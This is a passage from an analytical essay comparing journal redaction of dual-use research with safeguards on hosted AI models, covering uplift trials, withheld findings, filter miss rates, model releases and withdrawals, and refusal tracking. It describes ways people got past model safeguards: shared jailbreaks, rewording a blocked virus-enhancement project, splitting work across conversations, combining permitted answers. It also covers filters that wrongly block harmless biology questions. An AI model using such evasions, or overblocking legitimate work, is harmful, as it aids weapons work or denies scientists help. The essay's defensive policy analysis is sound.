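In a separate trial that was closer to the actual concern, five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced model user, planned a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Testers also found that the model tended toward complicated designs and excessive optimism, and recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts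 but could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of developing a new weapon.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September 2026. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The first part of this judgment is more worrying than the laboratory trial's results, but the two concern different models, and Anthropic's tests relied heavily on written and computer tasks. In an outside review, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

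The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that tests of the company's 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, had clearly shown that the models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, Anthropic wrote, "we cannot make that same assurance".

That statement is about sophisticated users, so it does not contradict the laboratory trial with beginners. Anthropic also reports that it has lost confidence, not that it has found the models enabled a weapon. It adds that evaluations cannot show whether anyone would use a capability to build a weapon, and it does not present its five cases of possible biological misuse as evidence of an imminent threat. Sceptics can therefore no longer rely on the developer's reassurance about experts, but there is still no direct measurement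 of how much the models help them.

The sceptical case is much weaker in cybersecurity, where a model can do much of the work itself. Anthropic's September report describes individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that, a year earlier, would have required many skilled people. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work when attackers broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and had no comparison group, so the report can't be used to measure uplift. It does show attackers using models successfully, which the evidence in biology does not show.

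### What nobody has measured

Published trials have tested novices in laboratories and experts on desk-based tasks, but there appears to be no randomised trial of experts in a laboratory. Righetti expects such trials to be substantially harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and dangerous work needs closer oversight. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the novice trial with 2026 models, or followed a model's effect through the whole chain that Peppin and colleagues describe.

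There is also no direct measurement of how much harm the restrictions prevent. Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off, and Anthropic ran its human trials on a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Such trials can indicate only the most that a filter could achieve. If a model makes success R times as likely, a perfect filter would prevent this share of the successes that would otherwise occur:

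1 − 1/R

With the laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42, the share a filter would prevent is about 30 percent. It is about 62 percent at the top of the credible interval and zero at the bottom. These figures apply to novices doing single laboratory tasks with 2025 models, and they would be higher for any group that gains more from a model. Measuring the real effect would require a third group that used a model with its safeguards on.

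Such a trial would also have to account for what people do after a refusal. In one of Anthropic's cases, a reseller arranged for another company's more permissive model to handle requests that Claude would refuse, so the restriction may have changed little except which company answered. In another, the classifiers confined a researcher planning bird flu experiments to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got limited, mostly clerical help, substantially less than a stronger model would have given.

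## One fixed text or endless versions

When the NSABB advised cutting a passage from the bird flu papers, the cut would have applied to every reader. A model can produce the same information again in different words, and someone else's model can produce it without access to the first answer. Researchers and companies have still withheld particular results that AI systems gave them. Two of these cases suggest that withholding can be worthwhile, mainly because it gains time.

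### A drug company's list of poisons

In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, held a conference on how people might misuse new technology. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for drugs for rare diseases. To see what would happen, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, set their drug-design model to propose poisons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a 2015 Mac took less than six hours to produce 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new.

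Ekins and Urbina worried that they had already gone too far, so they did not narrow the list further and never made or tested any of the molecules. They described the exercise at the conference and, in March 2022, in a journal commentary, but withheld the molecules and some details of the method. Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) reports that Urbina keeps the list encrypted on a computer with no internet connection. Ekins refused when White House officials asked for it. He also turned down other scientists because he feared that chemists would pick out the molecules that were easiest to make.

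The commentary went through several rounds of cuts, and publication took five months. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Spiez Laboratory approved the manuscript before the authors submitted it, and that the editor and reviewers then removed details the authors had left in. These were good conditions for publication control because the text was short and its authors wanted to be careful.

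None of this made it harder to produce another list. The company's software resembled open-source tools, and its training data came from a public database. Ekins told Radiolab that other people could do the same and might already have done it. The programme's presenter thought basic programming knowledge and an ordinary laptop would be enough, which probably understates the difficulty, because the company had years of experience with such software. But the list itself took only one night of computing. Somebody who ran a similar program would probably get many molecules that were not on the first list, and some of those might be just as dangerous.

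Withholding the list therefore mainly hindered chemists who could make a molecule but couldn't write the software to find one. That group has probably shrunk since 2022, because AI models now write code on request.

It is also unclear how dangerous the list was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, compared it on Radiolab to the ingredients for a very elaborate cake, which would still take a top chef and a full kitchen to bake. She said that scientists who tried to make known chemicals more harmful very often failed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer drug design, says the exercise showed how easily researchers could redirect a model, but couldn't show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody made one. If so, the tool is more of a lasting hazard than the list.

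Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors recommended more ethics training and a code of conduct for the field. They also suggested waiting lists, so that a company could check people's credentials before granting access to its tools, and hosted access, so that it could control how people used the model. Ekins told Scientific American that a company could also cap the number of molecules a user could generate at once. This is close to the per-request control that chatbot developers later adopted. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules could be premature until somebody showed that the technology readily led to weapons. In the later slides, Ekins asks whether the work should have been published at all, even though it got many more people to take the problem seriously.

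### Weaknesses that two companies found separately

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

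If two companies can find such weaknesses within months, a third may be able to do so too. The statement doesn't specify whether they found the same ones. Two leading American laboratories also have more in common with each other than with most possible attackers, so their results are weaker evidence than two unrelated discoveries would be. But the companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing cryptography makes it stronger.

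A mathematical weakness is especially hard to keep secret by withholding a document, because a rival needs no laboratory, samples or leaked file to find the weakness. A rival does need a sufficiently capable model or very good mathematicians. Ekins and Urbina could control who used their own software, but similar open-source tools were available to anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI control the models that made the discoveries, and probably few others have anything as capable. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are strengthening safeguards on both commercial and internal ones, so that the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without those safeguards, keeping the methods secret would achieve little, because a customer might get them from the next model the companies released.

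Anthropic publishes some findings of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, neither of which affected any system in use. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that in November the company first shared findings privately about lattice cryptography, a family of methods used in some newer standards. Papers on that work are now public. The company seems to decide case by case, much as the NSABB did, and a lot seems to depend on how soon anyone could use a finding to cause harm.

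### What to do with the time

If others will eventually make the same discovery, the value of withholding it depends on what defenders can do first. In cryptography, they have the clear task of moving their systems to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish this several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. The discovery therefore needs to stay secret for about seven months to protect their own systems, though many other organisations will probably take longer to move.

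Keeping the secret for even part of that time helps, because every system that moves before a rival makes the discovery is protected from then on. Moving does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and may later be able to read.

Nobody knows how long a rival would need. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to lag six to twelve months behind closed ones, which is a rough guide to how soon others might have a comparable model. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports on an August open letter in which more than 100 companies said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, though the signers include companies that sell AI models and security services. Both estimates concern AI abilities in general, and a particular discovery could take much more or less time. Still, planning on the secret lasting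 for years would be rash.

The list of molecules has no equivalent of moving to a new standard. Governments could use extra time to improve treatments or tighten checks on companies that make chemicals to order, but they would not know which molecules to prepare for, because Ekins withheld the list from defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government first and withheld the details from everyone else, which makes better use of the delay.

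The delay also depends on whether the discoverers reveal that a finding exists. Urbina worried that publicity would "inspire instead of prevent". Somebody who knows that a weakness exists has a good reason to search for it, and with AI the search may take only computing time. Knodel, writing two days before the joint statement, argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and described ten days of rumours and alarmed headlines about AI and encryption. But defenders are unlikely to replace their cryptography years ahead of schedule if nobody gives them a reason. As a compromise, the companies announced that weaknesses exist without naming the algorithms. The NSABB had first wanted a similar compromise for the bird flu papers.

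### Repeated tries against a filter

A filter on a hosted model has to classify each text by its meaning, because the same advice can be worded in too many ways for a list of forbidden sentences to work. It will sometimes be wrong. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate the consequences, and do not describe any real product.

Suppose that a filter misses a fraction m of forbidden requests. It catches any one of them with probability 1 − m. If the tries are independent, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

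P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a filter misses one forbidden request in 1,000, a person who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the developer cuts the miss rate to one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10 percent, but 10,000 tries would bring it back to about 63 percent. A reader of a redacted paper can't recover the missing paragraph by opening the journal again.

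The developer of a hosted model can respond by closing accounts. Suppose that each blocked try leads to closure with probability b. Every try then has one of three results. It succeeds, with probability m; the filter blocks it and the developer closes the account, with probability (1 − m)b; or the filter blocks it and the account stays open, which leaves the person where they started. Only a success or a closure ends the process, so the chance that success comes first is

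P(success before closure) = m ÷ (m + (1 − m)b)

With m = 0.1% and b = 5%, this is about 2%. An account lasts about 20 tries on average, far fewer than the 1,000 in the first calculation. The table gives the results for three miss rates, with b at 5%.

| Share of forbidden requests missed | Chance of a success in 1,000 tries, no closures | Chance of a success before an account closes | Accounts needed for an even chance |
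|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 17% | About 4 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2% | About 35 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.2% | About 350 |

Closing an account helps much less if the person can easily open another. Fifty accounts that last 20 tries each provide about 1,000 tries, so with a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 63 percent. Closure makes the person use up accounts as well as tries but leaves the filter's accuracy unchanged, so its value depends on how hard accounts are to get and whether the developer can tell that several belong to the same person.

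Account closure also affects people who have done nothing wrong. If a chemist makes 1,000 legitimate requests in a year, the filter wrongly blocks one in 200, and each block carries a 5 percent chance of closure, the chemist has about a 22 percent chance of losing the account that year. A developer would therefore want to look at the pattern of someone's requests before closing an account, but this takes longer and may give a real attacker more tries.

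### Why the tries are not independent

The formulas assume that each try has the same independent chance of success, but a filter's mistakes tend to cluster. For example, a filter might always miss one kind of forbidden request, which makes up one in 1,000 forbidden requests, and catch all the others. Its average miss rate would be 0.1 percent, but repeating a request would make no difference, because the first kind would always get through and the others never would.

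People also learn from refusals, which can make later attempts more likely to work. A success can help even more. Working jailbreaks may be rare, but anyone who has one can reuse or share it until the developer fixes the fault, so the hundredth request may be far easier than the first.

The developer can learn as well. It may become stricter with an account after several blocks, or retrain the filter on what its monitors have found, and either would make later tries less likely to succeed. The simple formula therefore overestimates the chance of success for a person who keeps repeating a failed request, and may underestimate it for one who learns faster than the developer does. Even so, as the formula implies, a low miss rate gives little protection when trying again takes little effort and nobody responds to the failures. For the same reason, a miss rate is hard to interpret unless the number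 and variety of tries behind it are also reported.

Attempts by different people can also be connected. If thousands of users share what they learn, all of them may soon be able to repeat one person's success, and until the developer responds, the outcome begins to resemble a leaked paper.

### Permitted answers and missing passages

A filter that caught every forbidden request could still let the forbidden information out. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) found that permitted answers can be combined to reveal one the model is supposed to withhold. They also proved that guarantees against this make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users.

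Limiting the total makes the service less useful to legitimate users. Suppose a developer wants k answers together to reveal no more than an amount L of dangerous information. If the answers' contributions add up, the developer can guarantee this by holding each answer to L/k. The limit on each answer gets tighter as the number of permitted questions grows, and it applies equally to a student who asks only one. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a defence in which the service sometimes returns nothing. If the service answers half of the requests subject to this defence, a legitimate user gets on average half the usual benefit from them.

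Few customers would pay for a service like that. Commercial services instead use filters to meet a lower standard, making misuse slow and difficult, which lets them answer most ordinary questions in full. Glukhov and colleagues therefore give a good reason to distrust any promise that a filter will keep a subject secret, but a weaker reason to abandon filters, because a filter that can't guarantee secrecy can still stop many people.

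Readers of a redacted paper can also work out what is missing, as the experts who met in Geneva in 2012 pointed out about the bird flu manuscripts. Glukhov and colleagues draw a comparison with anonymised data. Organisations used to remove names and other identifying details from records and assume that nobody could then tell whose they were. Researchers still identified some of the people by matching unusual combinations of the remaining details with information from elsewhere. Checking the records alone could not reveal this problem, and checking a redacted paper alone has the same limitation.

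Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to data or query results. The method mathematically guarantees that no single person's record has much influence on what others see, but it makes results less accurate for everyone who uses the data.

A redacted paper contains a fixed set of clues, so reviewers can read all of them before publication, and a reader who gets stuck has to look elsewhere. A person using a chatbot can ask another question about exactly the part they don't understand, and no reviewer can read every possible answer in advance. However, an editor never finds out what readers have worked out from a paper, while the developer of a hosted model may notice where a series of questions is leading, if its monitors can tell that the questions come from the same person.

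## What can be taken back after release

Noticing where a series of questions is leading helps only if the developer can still act. A journal can retract a paper but can't recall the copies already distributed.

An answer from a hosted model is beyond recall too, but it goes to one person first, and the developer can change the filter, close the account or withdraw the model before many others get the same help. The damage from a fault therefore depends on how long the fault lasts:

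dangerous answers released = answers per day × days until the developer fixes the fault

Suppose a fault in an AI service lets through five dangerous answers a day, and the developer takes ten days to find and fix it. The developer can't take back those fifty answers, and some recipients may share theirs, but the service gives out no more through that fault. With open weights, the developer can't stop the total from growing. In 2019, AI researchers debated the release of models as a kind of publication.

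### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could often write a coherent page on a familiar subject. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, which came from 8 million web pages. It compared its choice with older debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

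*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine months that followed. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it watched online forums for signs of misuse and shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers. Nobody could reverse a release, but OpenAI could still stop before the next one. In August, it wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a worrying result from a research partner, might change its plans for the full model.

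Neither changed them. One partner did show that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that anyone had gone further. However, it mostly looked at public forums, and it acknowledged that a government or a skilled criminal group would be harder to observe.

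OpenAI called the arrangement "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to write a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that OpenAI's critics borrowed from the same field, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed open access to prepare. One critic thought several months was too long, because software researchers often wait only about one month.

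Shevlane and Dafoe think the borrowed ideas fit AI poorly. They give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no company can fix with an update. OpenAI hoped its delay would give the public time to become more suspicious of what they read, a much vaguer remedy than a patch.

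The delay also depended on nobody else releasing an equivalent model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish a version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, released their model's weights before OpenAI released its own, partly to show that withholding them was futile. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimate that training the model took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. The model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

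OpenAI had expected something like this. It had hoped only to limit who could release such a model at first and give people time to discuss the consequences, and it got at least six months. But in November, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did.

Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the students' substitute for the missing dataset was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023. Downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in a month. Gokaslan thinks it became a standard because OpenAI never released the original. The dataset was ordinary web text, but if it had contained something dangerous, by then nobody could have withdrawn it.

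The comparison with a scientific paper suited GPT-2 because OpenAI was deciding whether to release a file, which it could finish, study and share with selected people before making it public. The comparison did not suit the model's answers. OpenAI published large samples of GPT-2's text to help researchers detect machine writing, but nobody could tell from them what the model would write for the next user. The 2019 debate is therefore a better guide to releasing weights than to running a chatbot.

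A hosted model can also become a published one by accident. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, the company received a US government order that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

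Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a possible way past Fable 5's safeguards. The company complied with the directive but objected that the problem was narrow and that other public models could already do the same things. It argued that companies could release almost nothing new if governments recalled models on such grounds. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model through a fair legal process based on technical facts.

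Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Fable 5 had been available for three days and offline for almost nineteen.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to deal with the reported problem, but this also made the filters flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set up a team to watch for new reports around the clock.

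Ron Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send his bird flu paper to *Science*. The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 three days after its release and could still cut off every user. If Anthropic had released the weights instead, the same order could have stopped the company from distributing more copies but would not have disabled those already downloaded.

The withdrawal did not, however, take back the answers people had received in the first three days. Although the order was aimed at foreigners, Americans also lost access to the model because Anthropic didn't know which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality.

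The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but not that this withdrawal was necessary. It is also hard to say whether it prevented any harm. Most of the public evidence about the fault comes from Anthropic, which considered it minor. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong.

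Correcting a service also requires records of what happened on it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks, so it can review past use in a way no journal can. Some users refuse such terms, including the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning in AI models. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions.

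In August, Anthropic loosened a different filter. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic chose to release the model early with an overly strict filter rather than delay it for weeks or months to build a better one. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter, which let the model answer many more questions about health and basic biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

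A journal could publish a paper without its methods and print them a year later, but it couldn't take the methods back once they were printed. An editor can correct only the mistake of withholding too much, so publication control favours caution at the start. The developer of a hosted model can later restrict or loosen what the model answers, but can't take back answers the model has already given. This makes a trial release easier to justify, and also means that a safeguard people rely on today may be weaker next month.

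### Safeguards that change after launch

Outsiders often can't see such changes unless they ask a model the same questions again. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, does this with a test called BioTIER. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models 542 biology questions, ten times each. Experts had judged that models should refuse to answer 398 of these for the general public and answer the other 144. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it lacked the substance the question asked for, whether the model declined or a filter blocked the exchange.

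Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same questions and grading. Three of the four had changed considerably. SecureBio then began testing a range of models regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more large changes in October and early November.

| Model | What the score measures | Earlier score | Later score |
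|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 45.5% (May) | 73.5% (July) |
| GPT-5.5 | Hazardous prompts refused | 67.2% (May) | 52.3% (July) |
| Grok 4.20 | Hazardous prompts refused | 80.2% (May) | 68.0% (July) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hazardous prompts refused | 94.9% (May) | 95.0% (July) |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |
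| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) |

Random variation in the models' answers can't explain the changes between May and July. Each score is an average of 3,980 responses (398 prompts asked ten times). Even if every response were a coin toss, the standard error of a score would be √(0.25 ÷ 3,980), or about 0.8 percentage points. Three of the scores moved by 12 to 28 points.

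Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from about 46 to 74 percent, probably because of a new or stricter filter. In May the model produced all the refusals, while in July the surrounding service blocked almost all the prompts that went unanswered. The model answered nearly as many harmless prompts as before, so Google seems to have made it safer with little effect on legitimate users.

GPT-5.5 and both Grok models became more permissive. Grok 4.7 also answered slightly more harmless prompts as its refusals fell, so xAI may have relaxed a filter that was blocking harmless requests. In one week, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts to about 82, while still refusing around 99 percent of the hazardous ones. This fits Anthropic's statement that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

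SecureBio asks its questions directly, so its scores don't show how well a safeguard would resist a jailbreak or how much a permitted answer would help someone. Many of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, so Opus 5.5 probably refuses a much smaller share of ordinary biology questions. Most of the other models SecureBio followed in October also barely changed. A launch result may hold for months, but an outsider can't know whether it has without testing again.

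Developers usually report safety results in a model card, a document published with a new model. Anybody who relied on the May results in July would have underestimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards and overestimated GPT-5.5's, although both models had kept their names. When the NSABB approved the bird flu papers in March 2012, its members knew what readers would see for as long as the journals existed. People who approve a hosted model at launch can't be sure what it will answer a few months later.

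Filters complicate tests of ability as well. *The Batch*, a weekly AI newsletter, reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Fable 5 scored 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the ones the filters had blocked, and 56 percent when the testers counted every blocked question as a failure. A test without the filters would measure a model the public can't use, and Anthropic can change the filtered service at any time after it is tested.

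### How soon open models catch up

A developer can't update the safeguards on open weights after release, and open models tend to start with weaker ones. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate of the open-weight models in the BioTIER tests. It refused 47.1 percent of the hazardous prompts, about half the rate of the leading Claude models.

But the permanence of open weights is useful to many people. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and no company or government can switch it off overnight, the way Fable 5 was switched off for its customers. A scientist can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later.

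The gap between open and hosted models determines how much time a developer gains by restricting a hosted one. Researchers estimate the gap by checking how long ago the best closed models reached an open model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. CAISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

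The lag in cybersecurity seems to be somewhat longer than Epoch AI's general averages. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. Barry's Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave a similar figure in October. The two studies use different tests and models, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

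The best open models in late 2026 trail the best closed models by roughly three to seven months, a shorter lag than O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025. But the average lag doesn't reliably predict the lag for any one ability. Two closed models made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and UK AISI warned that open models might not match it on the usual schedule. That summer, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models.

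Models a few months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Responsible disclosure depends on a fix reaching users before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals, and a model that anyone can run makes this less likely.

Open weights have to be reviewed before release. But in August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models did not cover open ones.

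## Telling a legitimate scientist from a dangerous one

A developer can correct its filter only if it can tell which answers were mistakes. In biology this is often hard, because someone developing a vaccine and someone planning a weapon may ask identical questions. Research oversight reduces the problem by collecting more information. A scientist who submits a project for review gives a name, an employer, a laboratory and a full plan, and a reviewer who is still unsure can ask for more. A filter has only the text of a conversation, which may concern one small part of the work.

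In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes weapons engineers who split their projects across many conversations so that no single conversation revealed the full purpose. But honest scientists also work in pieces, asking for help with a statistical test one day and a paragraph the next, so it is hard to learn much about a person from a single request.

### Five cases in biology

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that anyone intended harm.

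The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make a virus that already infects people spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could lead to better vaccines, or to a more dangerous virus. The application suggested the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange, this combination worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate.

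The request was traced to an unauthorised service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told government authorities and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit the project's write-ups, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. The project had been blocked at an earlier stage, and it got help this time because the wording was different.

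The second case was the bird flu research that the classifiers confined to Anthropic's weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and appeared to belong to a credible institution. The work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also create a dangerous strain. The NSABB had argued about the same two possibilities in 2011, when it had complete manuscripts to review.

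In the third case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the genes that a family of viruses uses to disable immune defences. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic points out that the findings would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable those defences.

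The last two cases involved researchers who used Claude to design molecules based on venoms and toxins. Both described mainly medical goals, such as new painkillers, and both worked in state-supported programmes. The classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were experts designing new molecules. One researcher told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in quarterly progress reports. This might have been an attempt to conceal weapons work, but a scientist protecting unpublished results could give the same instruction.

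Anthropic banned the accounts in these two cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. It did not have to decide what the research was for, and probably could not have. Its report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist in such a programme could honestly answer every question about the purpose of their work and still be helping to build a weapon.

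Some coverage of Anthropic's report makes the safeguards sound more decisive than they were. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five chats that the company voluntarily blocked. The classifiers blocked the first grant application, but most of the work in the last three cases went ahead until Anthropic found the accounts. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's reading of the evidence, because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists.

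The progress reports do show one way a developer can know more than a review committee. Whoever received the reports saw only vague descriptions, while Anthropic could see the instruction to make them vague. A committee depends on what scientists choose to submit, but an AI company may have their drafts, data and failed attempts. Its investigators can use this material to understand a project much better than the live filter could. But they need a reason to look at the account, and by then the user already has the answers.

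### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Dangerous requests are probably very rare, which makes even an accurate filter wrong about most of the people it blocks. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The filter blocks 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. This is the share of all traffic that Anthropic's newer classifier system flagged in December 2025, but the other numbers are invented. The number of harmless requests blocked is

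(10,000,000 − 10) × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Even if the filter catches all 10 dangerous requests, the share of blocked requests that are dangerous is only

10 ÷ (10 + 5,000) ≈ 0.2%

The filter stops about 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one. The developer would have to cut the false refusal rate to one in a million, 500 times lower than in the example, for half of the blocked requests to be dangerous.

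The filter may still be worth having. It narrows 10 million requests to about 5,000, and if one of the 10 could contribute to a pandemic, many people would accept 5,000 interruptions to stop it. But a single block is very weak evidence against a user, so a developer that closed an account after every block would nearly always punish someone harmless.

People could review the blocked requests instead. At ten minutes each, 5,010 requests would take 835 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one reviewer. A large company could afford that. But ten minutes may not be enough, since Anthropic's investigators could not determine the purpose of a project even after examining entire accounts.

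The burden of wrongly blocked requests also falls on a small group. If biologists send 1 percent of all requests, they send 100,000 in this example. If all the harmless requests that the filter blocks come from biologists, it blocks 5 percent of their requests, a hundred times the average for the service.

The NSABB had an easier task because editors and funders had already picked out the two bird flu manuscripts. A developer can also narrow its search, but that may not help enough. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable potential for misuse.

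### Sorting questions by who may ask them

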